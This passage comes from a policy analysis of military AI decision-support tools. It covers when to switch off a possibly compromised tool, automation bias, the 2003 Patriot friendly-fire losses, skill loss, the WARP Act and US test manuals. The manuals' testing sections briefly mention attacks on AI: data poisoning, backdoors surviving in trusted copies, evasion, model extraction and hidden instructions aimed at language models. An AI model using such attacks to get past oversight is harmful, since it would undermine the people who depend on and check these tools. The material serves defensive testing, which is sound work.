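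p × C > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + C).

If C is nine times B, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. At a 15% chance of compromise, the staff should therefore switch the tool off, even though it will be sound 85% of the time, because leaving a compromised tool on does much more harm than switching off a sound one.

The threshold varies with the mission. For a tool that proposes targets in a town, C includes dead civilians, while B may be a few hours' delay, so a slight suspicion is enough to justify switching it off. An air-defence battery under missile attack may be unable to stop the missiles without its software, so B may be as large as C, and the threshold rises to 50%. A good fallback lowers the threshold by making B smaller. But if the fallback reads the same corrupted data store, switching off the tool loses its help without removing the danger.

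An enemy can exploit this rule without compromising anything. Suppose the staff put the chance of compromise at 2%, and then find traces of an intruder. Such traces appear in 60% of cases where a tool is compromised and in 10% of cases where it is not. The new probability is

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

That is just over the 10% threshold, so the tool is switched off. If the enemy left the traces on purpose and never touched the model, it has caused the loss B with only a clumsy break-in, or perhaps a rumour.

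The staff can defend themselves by allowing for fakes. If they know that the enemy plants such traces often enough for them to appear in 40% of cases without a compromise, the same calculation puts the probability of a compromise at only about 3%, and they leave the tool on. Unfortunately, they will then also tend to ignore the traces of a real compromise. They need evidence that is hard to fake, such as a comparison of the model's files with a trusted copy, though this would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the trusted copy.

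A middle option is to keep the tool and have people check its output. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that B is 10, C is 90, and checking adds a loss of 2 but prevents 80% of the harm from a compromise. The expected loss with checking is then 2 + 0.2 × 90 × p, or 2 + 18p. The table compares the three options.

| Chance of compromise | Keep using it | Keep and check | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
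| 10% | 9.0 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| 40% | 36.0 | 9.2 | 6.0 |

With these figures, checking is the best choice whenever the chance of compromise is between about 3% and 29%. It also makes a bluff less effective, since an enemy who raises the suspected chance of compromise to 11% now adds only 2 units of work for the staff, instead of the 10 they would lose by giving up a sound tool. The advantage depends on the checkers having a source the adversary has not tampered with, and on enough of them still being able to do the work by hand.

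## What people can do when they must work without the AI

When a tool fails or its users switch it off, people have to do the work. They can do it only if they notice the failure, take over in time and still have the skill, and if there are enough of them. Even expert analysts are a poor fallback if none of them realises that the tool is wrong, or if there are too few of them for the work.

### Noticing that the tool is wrong

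Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. It can lead an analyst to miss a launcher because the software drew no box around it, or to accept the label "launcher" when the video plainly shows a fuel tanker.

People easily get into the habit of not checking a good tool, because checks rarely find an error. Suppose a tool is right 99% of the time and each check takes five minutes. An analyst who checks everything will find about one error in every eight hours of checking. Colleagues who check nothing will look much faster and almost as accurate until the tool gets worse.

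*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces over-reliance on automated tools to the user's experience and trust, the tool's design and the organisation. The organisation matters because even a sceptical analyst will check the tool's output less if the commander praises only speed.

Medical researchers have tested automation bias in controlled experiments. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this work, Sánchez (2026) reports that people read medical images much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, a model's errors misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

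People can also trust a tool too little. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians worked through written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently did not copy whatever it proposed, and they would have scored higher if they had. Users need to know when the tool is likely to be wrong, because just telling them to be more suspicious would make some of them less accurate.

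Soldiers can sometimes tell when an algorithm is performing worse. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, developed Maven for targeting. Soldiers recalled noticing that an algorithm's performance dropped as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. These soldiers had unusual advantages, with engineers at hand and regular exercises in which to try each new version. Interviews are also likely to miss failures that the soldiers didn't notice.

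The medical results probably transfer to analysts who label images, since the task is similar. A headquarters has an advantage because several people may see the same target before a strike, but each may assume that somebody else or the software has checked it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may check less because they believe the tool "already cross-checks everything". Targeting staff also get worse feedback than doctors, who can often confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy. The staff may never learn whether a burnt-out truck was a launcher.

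### Taking over in time

Noticing a problem does little good after the weapon has fired. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. People had the authority to prevent both shots.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the aircraft descended, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, flying straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

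The battery's crew also had little information that could contradict the software. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a radio challenge with a code identifying them as friendly, but the Tornado's had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. The battery had loaded only one of the two sets of codes in use. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. Investigators thought that the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had more information about the airspace.

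The second loss came on 2 April, when a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 (FlightGlobal, 2004). In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist whose work on Patriot goes back to the late 1970s, explains how a precaution contributed to it. After the Tornado was lost, units left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference created a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at whatever the software has classified as a threat. One launcher fired, and because there was no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

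The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating procedure in the war was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but the batteries in Iraq engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 friendly flights. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft, although that is only about one loss per 20,000 friendly flights.

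The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley doubts that they can exercise it reliably, because people are bad at staying alert while a machine does the work. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to prepare crews for "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks better training is part of the answer, because he regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice. But he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job.

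One objection is that the crews were not the main problem. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command's investigators blamed the Tornado's faulty identification equipment and found that the crew that shot it down had followed procedures and rules of engagement. *Machine Failing* (2024) focuses more on how armed forces buy software. If operators can comment only during final testing, it is too late to change the basic design, and they often end up with confusing controls. This fits the F/A-18 case well, because an officer should not be able to order a launch by mistake. Training alone therefore cannot guarantee that people will be able to work without the AI.

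Another objection is that waiting can also be fatal. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had definitely stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none did any damage. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Luckily, no more missiles came, but Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission.

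The Patriot cases apply most directly to weapons that act within seconds or minutes. A targeting staff considering a strike on a bridge may have hours to take over from a faulty tool, but it has less time as commanders demand speed. Army leaders hope Maven will let units make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Probasco. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, only slightly longer than the Patriot crew had.

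### Keeping the skill

The Patriot losses also led the Army to examine which skills its crews had lost. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army reduced crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War and had not fully restored them by 2017. Neither source measured the loss, and both describe training choices as a cause, so the case does not establish that using automation by itself erodes skill.

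The best-known measurement comes from Polish hospitals, where doctors used AI to find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. The AI marks suspicious spots on video from inside the patient, much as a recognition model marks vehicles on drone video. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after it came into routine use. The sample was 1,443 procedures, according to Sánchez. The share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

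That would mean doctors finding an adenoma in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 procedures. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 105 fewer. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients to groups, so something other than AI, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, may have changed between the two periods.

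*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such decline. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often each doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
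|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before AI. Among the experienced doctors, three improved between the first phase and the last and three got worse, which chance alone might produce.

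The trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish decline. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase. They were also still gaining experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of another long-term study reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that this other study has the same weakness.

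Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian trial measured it after the AI had gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once people work without the tool. If so, the Polish result is the better guide to the first hours of an outage, when analysts have been using the tool until it fails, and the Norwegian result to an outage that lasts for months. Staff would then perform worst just after losing the tool, so an enemy could gain an advantage by disabling it shortly before an attack.

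Pilots are another useful comparison because they usually fly with autopilots but must sometimes do without them. Simulator experiments suggest that airline pilots retain their manual flying skills fairly well with little practice, but have more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map. Headquarters staff may have similar trouble without AI, since nearly all their work is mental.

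All these findings concern people who had learned to do the job without automation. A doctor in Norway had to have performed at least 100 colonoscopies to join the trial, and an airline pilot learns to fly by hand before using an autopilot. An analyst who joins a headquarters today may never have searched for launchers without software. That analyst would have no manual skill to recover, so a few weeks of refresher training would not be enough. But soldiers spend much of peacetime training, which gives a force more chances to practise without AI than a busy hospital has.

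### Having enough people

Even a fully skilled staff may be far too small to do the work without the AI. In exercises, the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. According to Probasco, the corps did it with roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell had the support of more than 2,000 staff.

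If the output of one person working by hand has not changed since 2003, 20 people without Maven could do

20 / 2,000 = 0.01, or 1%

of the work. A target list that took them an hour with the tool would take 100 hours, or just over four days.

This estimate assumes that Maven is the only reason fewer people are needed, although satellites, networks and other software also improved between 2003 and the exercises. If those improvements tripled what a person can do without Maven, the figure would be 3%. The estimate also assumes that the 2,000 people did the same work as the 20. If some of the 2,000 did jobs that people outside the cell still do today, the true saving is smaller and the 1% figure is too low.

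Other assumptions make the estimate too high. It assumes that the 20 have the same manual skills as the staff of 2003, along with the maps, forms and communications for working by hand. It also assumes that they cover every specialist role. If the only person who can match weapons to targets is asleep, the other 19 may have to wait.

The evidence for the comparison is fairly thin. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise. The corps was firing at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The 1% figure is therefore useful mainly as a warning about scale. CSIS says that striking more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran was ten times what was possible before Maven. If staff size had stayed the same, losing the tool would leave about 10% of the output. That estimate is also weak, because planners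 had probably prepared many of those targets months earlier.

A force loses more when an AI tool fails if it cut staff after adopting the tool. In a large Swedish trial described by Sánchez, AI reduced the workload of reading breast scans by 44%. A clinic that cut its readers by the same proportion could still do 56% of the reading without AI. A headquarters that went from 2,000 people to 20 would have almost no one to fall back on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders impressed by a fast tool may underestimate how many people the work still needs, leaving the force less able to cope when the tool fails.

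A small staff can still be useful if it chooses its work carefully. If a commander needs only the ten most dangerous launchers out of 1,000 possible targets, 1% of the normal output is just enough, as long as someone can identify those ten without the tool. A force could also keep a reserve of trained analysts and send them wherever a tool fails. One reserve could support a single headquarters, but not every headquarters that lost Maven in the same outage.

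### Are the old skills worth keeping?

Training people to work without AI takes time away from training them to use it. Armed forces have let many skills lapse when a better method arrived. Most soldiers can no longer handle a horse, for example, and few people regret that. If AI makes a force much better on most days, that gain may justify worse performance on the few days without it.

The colonoscopy figures give a rough idea of when it would be. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma by 14.4 percentage points. The Polish study found a loss of 6.0 points when doctors worked without it. If f is the share of procedures that doctors perform without AI, the average gain is

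14.4 × (1 − f) − 6.0 × f,

which is positive as long as f is below about 71%. On these numbers, a hospital would benefit from AI even if the system were out of service on two days out of three. The calculation combines results from different hospitals, and the experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing from AI, so for them any loss of skill would be a net loss.

In comments on the Polish study collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert warned that a biased AI system could make its own mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it properly. The expert was replying to the case for AI, which they summarised as "who cares if more cancer is identified". Supervision depends on some of the skills that people would lose. For example, an analyst who can no longer recognise a launcher on video cannot tell when the software has mislabelled one.

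Averaging performance over days with and without AI also assumes that outages happen by chance, but in war an enemy will try to cause one on the day it would do the most harm. Losing a battle that day would outweigh doing better on the other 99.

In *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, Delaporte (2026) points out that armed forces kept teaching soldiers to use a map and compass after satellite navigation arrived. She argues that they should likewise learn to work with and without AI. The precedent is encouraging, but it makes the task look easier than it is, because a compass is cheap and a soldier can learn to use one in days. Maintaining a targeting staff of 2,000 in case Maven fails would cancel most of the savings that made Maven attractive.

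A force therefore has to choose which skills to keep. It can probably let routine skills lapse, such as typing target assignments into forms, because people could relearn them quickly. It has much better reason to keep the ability to recognise a target, judge whether a source is reliable and work out which targets matter most. These skills take years to build, and people also use them to check the AI while it is working. Not everyone needs all of them, but each shift needs enough people who have them all.

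### The research that the WARP Act would require

The US government seems to know little about how quickly its personnel lose such skills. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, published in March 2026, found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep AI users sharp or even monitoring how the tools affected them. A former senior officer who had helped to introduce AI in combat suggested that the rush to deploy it might explain this.

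The WARP Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would require research to fill this gap. A senior official would lead the research in coordination with bodies such as the Army Research Institute and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The bill would require researchers to measure how well people perform before they use AI, how their performance changes during routine work with it, how well they keep their skills when it is removed or unavailable, and how long they take to return to their original level. Researchers would also have to identify what helps people keep their skills.

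Suppose 100 analysts search stored drone video by hand and find 80% of the launchers. They use a recognition tool for six months, and then researchers switch it off. The analysts now find 65%, a loss of 15 percentage points, and need three weeks of practice to get back to 80%. If practising by hand for one day a month keeps a second group at 78%, a commander can prevent most of the loss with little training time.

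This design is better than a simple comparison before and after AI because it includes a recovery period. It still needs a group that never uses the tool. Otherwise, the fall from 80% to 65% might be only because the second set of videos was harder. The five requirements do not include such a group, but another part of the bill provides for a comparison with personnel who do equivalent tasks without AI, which would serve the purpose.

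A true baseline will be hard to get for many of the people it is most important to test. Maven already has tens of thousands of users, and researchers can no longer measure how well they worked before they started using it. Researchers could test new users instead, but recruits may differ from officers who learned the work by hand and later switched to software.

The five requirements also cover the four conditions for a human fallback unevenly. They cover skill well, but they do not require a trial in which the AI stays on and gives wrong answers, so a study could meet all five without testing whether people notice a silent failure. Researchers could add such a trial, because the bill also allows them to assess operators' confidence and the accuracy of their decisions under "simulated contested conditions". The requirements also do not include checking whether a unit has enough people. Even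 if a study found that every member of a 20-person cell had kept every skill, the cell would still be able to do only a small part of its normal work.

Military exercises could test these missing conditions sooner if commanders were willing to switch off or corrupt an AI tool partway through. Accidental failures are a poor substitute. When the Navy's drone boats came to a stop off the California coast, nobody was on board to take over, so the failure revealed more about the boats than about what sailors could have done without them.

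The bill requires the assessment to begin by 1 August 2027 and the first report to be submitted within a year of the bill becoming law. If it became law in December 2026, the department would have to report preliminary findings from experiments by December 2027, perhaps only four months after starting the assessment. The long-term results on skill loss and recovery would be due in December 2029. By then the analysts in the study would probably be using different models than at the start, and fewer of their colleagues would remember how to do the work without AI.

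## What current test rules require

While Congress considers the WARP Act, testers have to work with the US military's existing rules. Those rules cover deliberate attacks on AI in some detail, but the main manual on testing AI does not require a test of how staff cope with the AI switched off. It also leaves out the language models that targeting staff now use.

### Which rules are binding

US law requires operational and live-fire tests of major weapons, and the Department of Defense cannot drop those tests just by changing its own policy. Manuals and directives bind the offices that buy and test systems, but they have less force than law because the department can amend them or allow exceptions. Guidebooks only give advice, so a programme office can ignore one without breaking a rule, though its test may be worse.

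The most specific binding rule is DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It is unconfirmed whether the manual is still in force unchanged. The department has begun reissuing older manuals under its new name, the Department of War, so anyone planning to rely on this one should first check *DoW Issuances*, the official list of current rules.

### The manual on testing AI

Manual 5000.101 covers any tool that runs wholly or partly on AI, including decision-support tools as well as weapons. Live-fire testing must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". For a launcher-recognition model, testers would have to corrupt some of its data (poisoning), query it for information as an enemy might (interrogation), put decoys in front of its camera (evasion) and try to copy it (extraction).

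The manual sets no minimum strength for these attacks. A team could comply by trying one painted pattern and recording that the model resisted it. Several published defences were also tested too weakly by their designers.

Operational testers must also evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it operates outside its expected performance envelope, and whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. This is the rule most likely to expose a silent failure. For example, testers could alter a model so that it ignores one type of launcher and see whether the analysts notice. But the manual does not require testers to keep the fault secret, and analysts who have heard that something may be wrong will look much harder than usual.

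Testers must also combine the real system with simulation to explore "failure states" and learn how it performs "under degraded states safely". In simulation, a drone boat can stall in a narrow strait without putting real vessels at risk. The manual does not list which degraded states to simulate, so two teams could both comply but produce results that are hard to compare, for example if one simulates dust on a lens and the other a corrupted data store.

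Two further provisions deal with faults that appear later. If engineers compress a model to fit a smaller computer, as a headquarters might do to keep working through an outage, testers have to consider how the compression affects it. Test organisations must also support monitoring of fielded systems, including timely detection of drift and the ability to return to an earlier version or a "safer mode" when something goes wrong. Returning to an earlier version fixes a faulty update, but not a backdoor which that version already contains. A safer mode may leave more of the work to people, and the manual does not require a test of whether enough of them could do it.

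### What the manual leaves out

Manual 5000.101 does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning until test procedures for them "mature". Generative AI includes Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, and probably the agents in Agent Network. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which series of actions leads to a goal, matters more for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare among the uses of reinforcement learning.

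The manual therefore covers the vision model in Maven that draws a box around a launcher, but not the language model that then searches thousands of those boxes for a pattern. A test team could follow the manual exactly and approve the vision model without ever examining the language model, even though an analyst sees the output of both.

A reasonable defence of the exclusion is that a rule requiring tests nobody knew how to run would produce paperwork rather than evidence. The AI guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy". But the department used these models in a war without waiting for test methods. The manual also tells test planners to allow for hallucinations, so its drafters evidently knew about the problem.

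### The manuals on survivability and cyberattack

Despite the exclusion, language models still fall under Manual 5000.99, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), which covers military systems generally and makes no exception for generative AI. It requires tests in "contested, congested, and constrained" conditions against live threats, including cyberattack, jamming and attacks on data storage. Testers are to use the latest intelligence on what an enemy can do, which partly makes up for the AI manual's lack of a minimum attack strength. They must also be able to evaluate several threats at once, such as a missile strike combined with jamming.

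The manual divides this work into three parts. "Prevent" covers whether the system and its users can detect a threat and avoid harm from it. "Mitigate" covers how well they limit the damage when an attack gets through, and "recover" covers how they restore the system during and after the mission. If an intruder put false records into a headquarters' data store, testers would measure whether anybody noticed, what the staff did about the suspect targets, and how long they took to restore clean data.

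Manual 5000.99 also partly supplies the baseline that the WARP Act lacks. Testers must identify the worst conditions in which a system can still support its mission "at a stated likelihood of success". They might find that a headquarters has a 90% chance of finishing its target list on time until it loses a third of its video feeds. A commander who knew that limit could decide in advance when to change to the fallback. The requirement is much harder to meet for a language model because its summaries are hard to score.

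A newer manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), took effect on 25 February 2026 and moves some of this testing earlier, when engineers can still change the design cheaply. According to *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026), the manual requires tests of how well a system can prevent, detect, analyse and recover from cyber events, from early research to updates after fielding. It also gives more attention to the supply chain, where an attacker would try to plant a backdoor. Cyber tests would not show whether a painted roof or a wooden decoy could fool the system, since neither alters the software.

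### What the guidebooks advise

The two guidebooks from 2025 come closer to covering degraded-mode operations than the manuals do, but nobody has to follow them. The AI guidebook warns that many models do not "degrade smoothly" at the edge of their operating envelope. It contrasts them with aircraft, whose performance changes gradually except near known limits such as the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a learned model will fail suddenly, and these failures may be scattered through ordinary conditions.

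Estimating performance between tested conditions, a common way to plan tests, is less reliable for AI models. Suppose a recogniser scores 92% at a camera height of 50 metres and 88% at 100 metres. For most machines, it would be fair to assume about 90% at 75 metres, but a model might score only 40% there because of a quirk in its training images. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, with a red team using each result to choose what to test next.

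The guidebook also gives the most useful published list of checks on a fallback. For a system with runtime assurance, testers should verify that the monitor can tell when the AI is unreliable, that the system switches to the fallback and back quickly and reliably, and that the fallback can carry out the mission. If the fallback is a person, testers should check for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias. These checks would have been relevant to the Patriot crew that had one minute to overrule its software. Testers should also assess training on representative troops, not on engineers or hand-picked "golden" crews.

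The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure during a test. Testers can falsify sensor readings, insert software faults or override the controls, while a monitor can take over if the machine becomes dangerous. According to the guidebook, injected faults may not capture the complexity of the real world, and engineers find it hard to define the limits at which the monitor should take over.

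Most of this advice does not cover decision-support tools. The autonomy guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", and the AI guidebook leaves generative AI to a later edition. A language model that helps choose targets therefore falls outside the AI test manual and the autonomy guidebook, and the AI guidebook contains little guidance on it. The AI guidebook treats software built from human-written rules, such as Patriot's expert system, as ordinary software that needs no special methods. That is fair for the program itself, but people trusted Patriot's software too much as well, and the guidebook's advice on trust would have applied to them.

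### The rules against the four states

The table compares these documents with the four states in the WARP Act's definition.

| State | Binding manuals | Advice in the guidebooks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | Tests under jamming and cyberattack; recovery during and after the mission (5000.99) | Check the switch to the fallback, including a human one | The AI manual requires no run with the AI switched off |
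| Partially functional | Simulation of degraded states; detection of drift; users' recognition of odd behaviour (5000.101) | Measure the worst case; inject faults | No list of states to test, and no generative AI in the AI manual |
| Compromised | Data poisoning (5000.101); recovery from cyber events (5000.99 and the 2026 cyber manual) | Check training data for poisoning | No required test of when staff should stop using a suspect tool |
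| Under adversarial attack | Evasion, interrogation and extraction (5000.101); live and combined threats (5000.99) | Search for failures with a red team | No minimum strength of attack; the AI manual omits the language models that hidden instructions target |

The rules are strongest on attacks, probably because live-fire testing has always involved them, and weakest on AI that is simply unavailable. A test team can jam a headquarters' satellite link, observe that the software recovers within an hour, and write a favourable report without recording how many targets the staff handled during that hour. Directive 3000.09 limits what a weapon may do when its link fails, but the AI manual has no equivalent provision for the output of a staff that has lost its decision-support tool.

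### The push to field AI faster

While these rules were still new, the department's leaders began removing obstacles to fielding AI. The AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law, including those on testing, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The strategy also required the department to adopt new frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of their release. On 5 June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and repeated that deadline. The memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it assigned no office or money to that work.

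The board's power matters because most AI-specific test requirements are in manuals, not in law. The board could not abolish live-fire testing, which the law requires, but it could presumably excuse a programme from the poisoning and extraction tests in Manual 5000.101, since Congress did not write them. Exceptions are not necessarily a problem, and the manual already let the head of operational testing approve some. But that official is responsible for the quality of tests, whereas the board exists to remove barriers.

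The department argues for speed because an armed force gains nothing from a model still in a laboratory. When it put its AI office under the research and engineering chief in 2025, an official said the change would help to "deliver AI superiority from laboratory to battlefield" without adding layers of review, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The same chief also oversees developmental testing, so one official is now responsible for both how quickly AI is fielded and how it is checked beforehand.

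Slow testing leaves the force with outdated models. If testing takes six months and a better model appears every three, the force will always be two generations behind. Kane and Chaudhry agree many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. They also think the old habit of testing a system once and using it indefinitely cannot work for models that change all the time.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the department has removed the barriers without building the capacity to evaluate what it fields. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those figures date from 2025 and measure general knowledge answered from memory, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model errs when summarising an intelligence report. Their stronger argument is that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators will learn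 to distrust it and work around it, and the department will have gained nothing from fielding it early.

Thirty days is probably enough to test a model on stored questions, because software can run thousands of them overnight, but tests with people take longer. If a targeting staff needs 40 exercise runs of half a day each, the runs alone fill 20 of the roughly 21 working days in a 30-day period. That leaves one day to analyse the results and no time to fix anything. The department could field a new model for office work after a month and keep the old one for targeting until the staff tests are finished, but a single deadline for every use discourages this.

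### Fewer people to enforce the rules

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation wrote the AI test manual and oversees the tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. In his memo, he projected that the changes would save $300 million a year and improve "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". Staffing has partly recovered since.

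The office had 173 weapon programmes to oversee in 2025, an average of about 1.4 per post with 126 posts and nearly six with 30, although not every post involves overseeing programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, found that some staff had taken on programmes in fields they did not know. Staff told the auditors that the loss of expertise made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

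These views come from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But the concern is plausible for AI in particular, because an official who knows ships can see that a missile test used the wrong target but may not notice that a developer had access to the independent test data.

A second GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, examined whether AI projects follow the department's principles for responsible AI. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after fielding,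 and without that monitoring, drift could go unnoticed for months.

Ten selected projects cannot give a reliable rate for all 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The officials also had not broken a rule, because the principles come from a 2021 memo that Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters was "not a department instruction".

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the unit meant to help projects apply the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Its working council, where different parts of the department compare problems, stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that, during the gap, four organisations had difficulties that joint advice could have eased.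 GAO recommended a charter for the council and a remedy for the staff shortage. The department agreed to both, though KJZZ quotes GAO's finding that it was "unlikely to fill vacant positions".

### Reporting incidents after fielding

The House's defence bill, which is not yet law, includes an incident-tracking programme that would let testers in one unit learn about problems in another. The test manuals mostly lack a way to do this. If three headquarters reported that a recogniser failed in snow, testers could add snow to the next test.

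Any such programme will miss failures that people don't notice. Suppose AI tools fail 100 times in a year, with 40 outages and 60 silent failures. Staff report every outage but notice only one silent failure in ten. The record will then contain 46 incidents, 87% of them outages, although outages were only 40% of the failures. A department that used this record to set its test priorities would spend most of its effort on the failures that staff already handle best.

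Regular checks of a random sample of outputs would correct some of this, because they find errors nobody suspected. The programme would also need to record how often units use each tool, because ten incidents in 100 uses call for a very different response from ten in 100,000.

### Rules in other countries

The UK's main rule is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. British policy documents of this type separate binding direction from guidance, as the American manuals and guidebooks do. JSP 936 covers AI throughout its life and makes named senior officers responsible for it. It relies more on risk assessment than on a fixed list of attacks that testers must carry out. This approach can cover new kinds of model without an amendment, but it depends heavily on assessors anticipating the relevant failures.

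NATO has principles for military AI but no detailed public test manual. Its members agreed in 2021 that military AI should be reliable and governable, which includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A revised strategy in 2024 called for allies to share an approach to testing. National forces still test their own systems, so two allies could bring tools to the same operation that were tested quite differently. NATO's headquarters bought a version of Maven in 2025, so the alliance has a direct interest in what happens when that platform fails.

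Much less is public about how other powers test military AI. China told a UN weapons conference in 2021 that countries should make military AI safer, more reliable and easier to control, but this general commitment does not show how China tests its own systems. India launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy military AI in 2024, with robustness and security among its principles. No Chinese or Russian counterpart to Manual 5000.101 appears to be public. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether China and Russia test as thoroughly as the United States and keep the results secret, or field AI with few checks.

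## What a degraded-mode test should cover

The rules list few degraded states and set no common score, so testers have to decide which states to test and how to score the results. To illustrate how they might do this, we use an invented targeting cell of 20 people in a headquarters, who have to find enemy missile launchers and assign weapons to them. The cell's decision-support tool marks likely launchers on drone video, ranks them and proposes an aircraft or missile battery for each. The cell's fallback is to watch the video without the software and keep the target list in a spreadsheet.

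The test has to cover the operators as well as the tool. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has concentrated on the equipment and neglected how it fits in with its operators.

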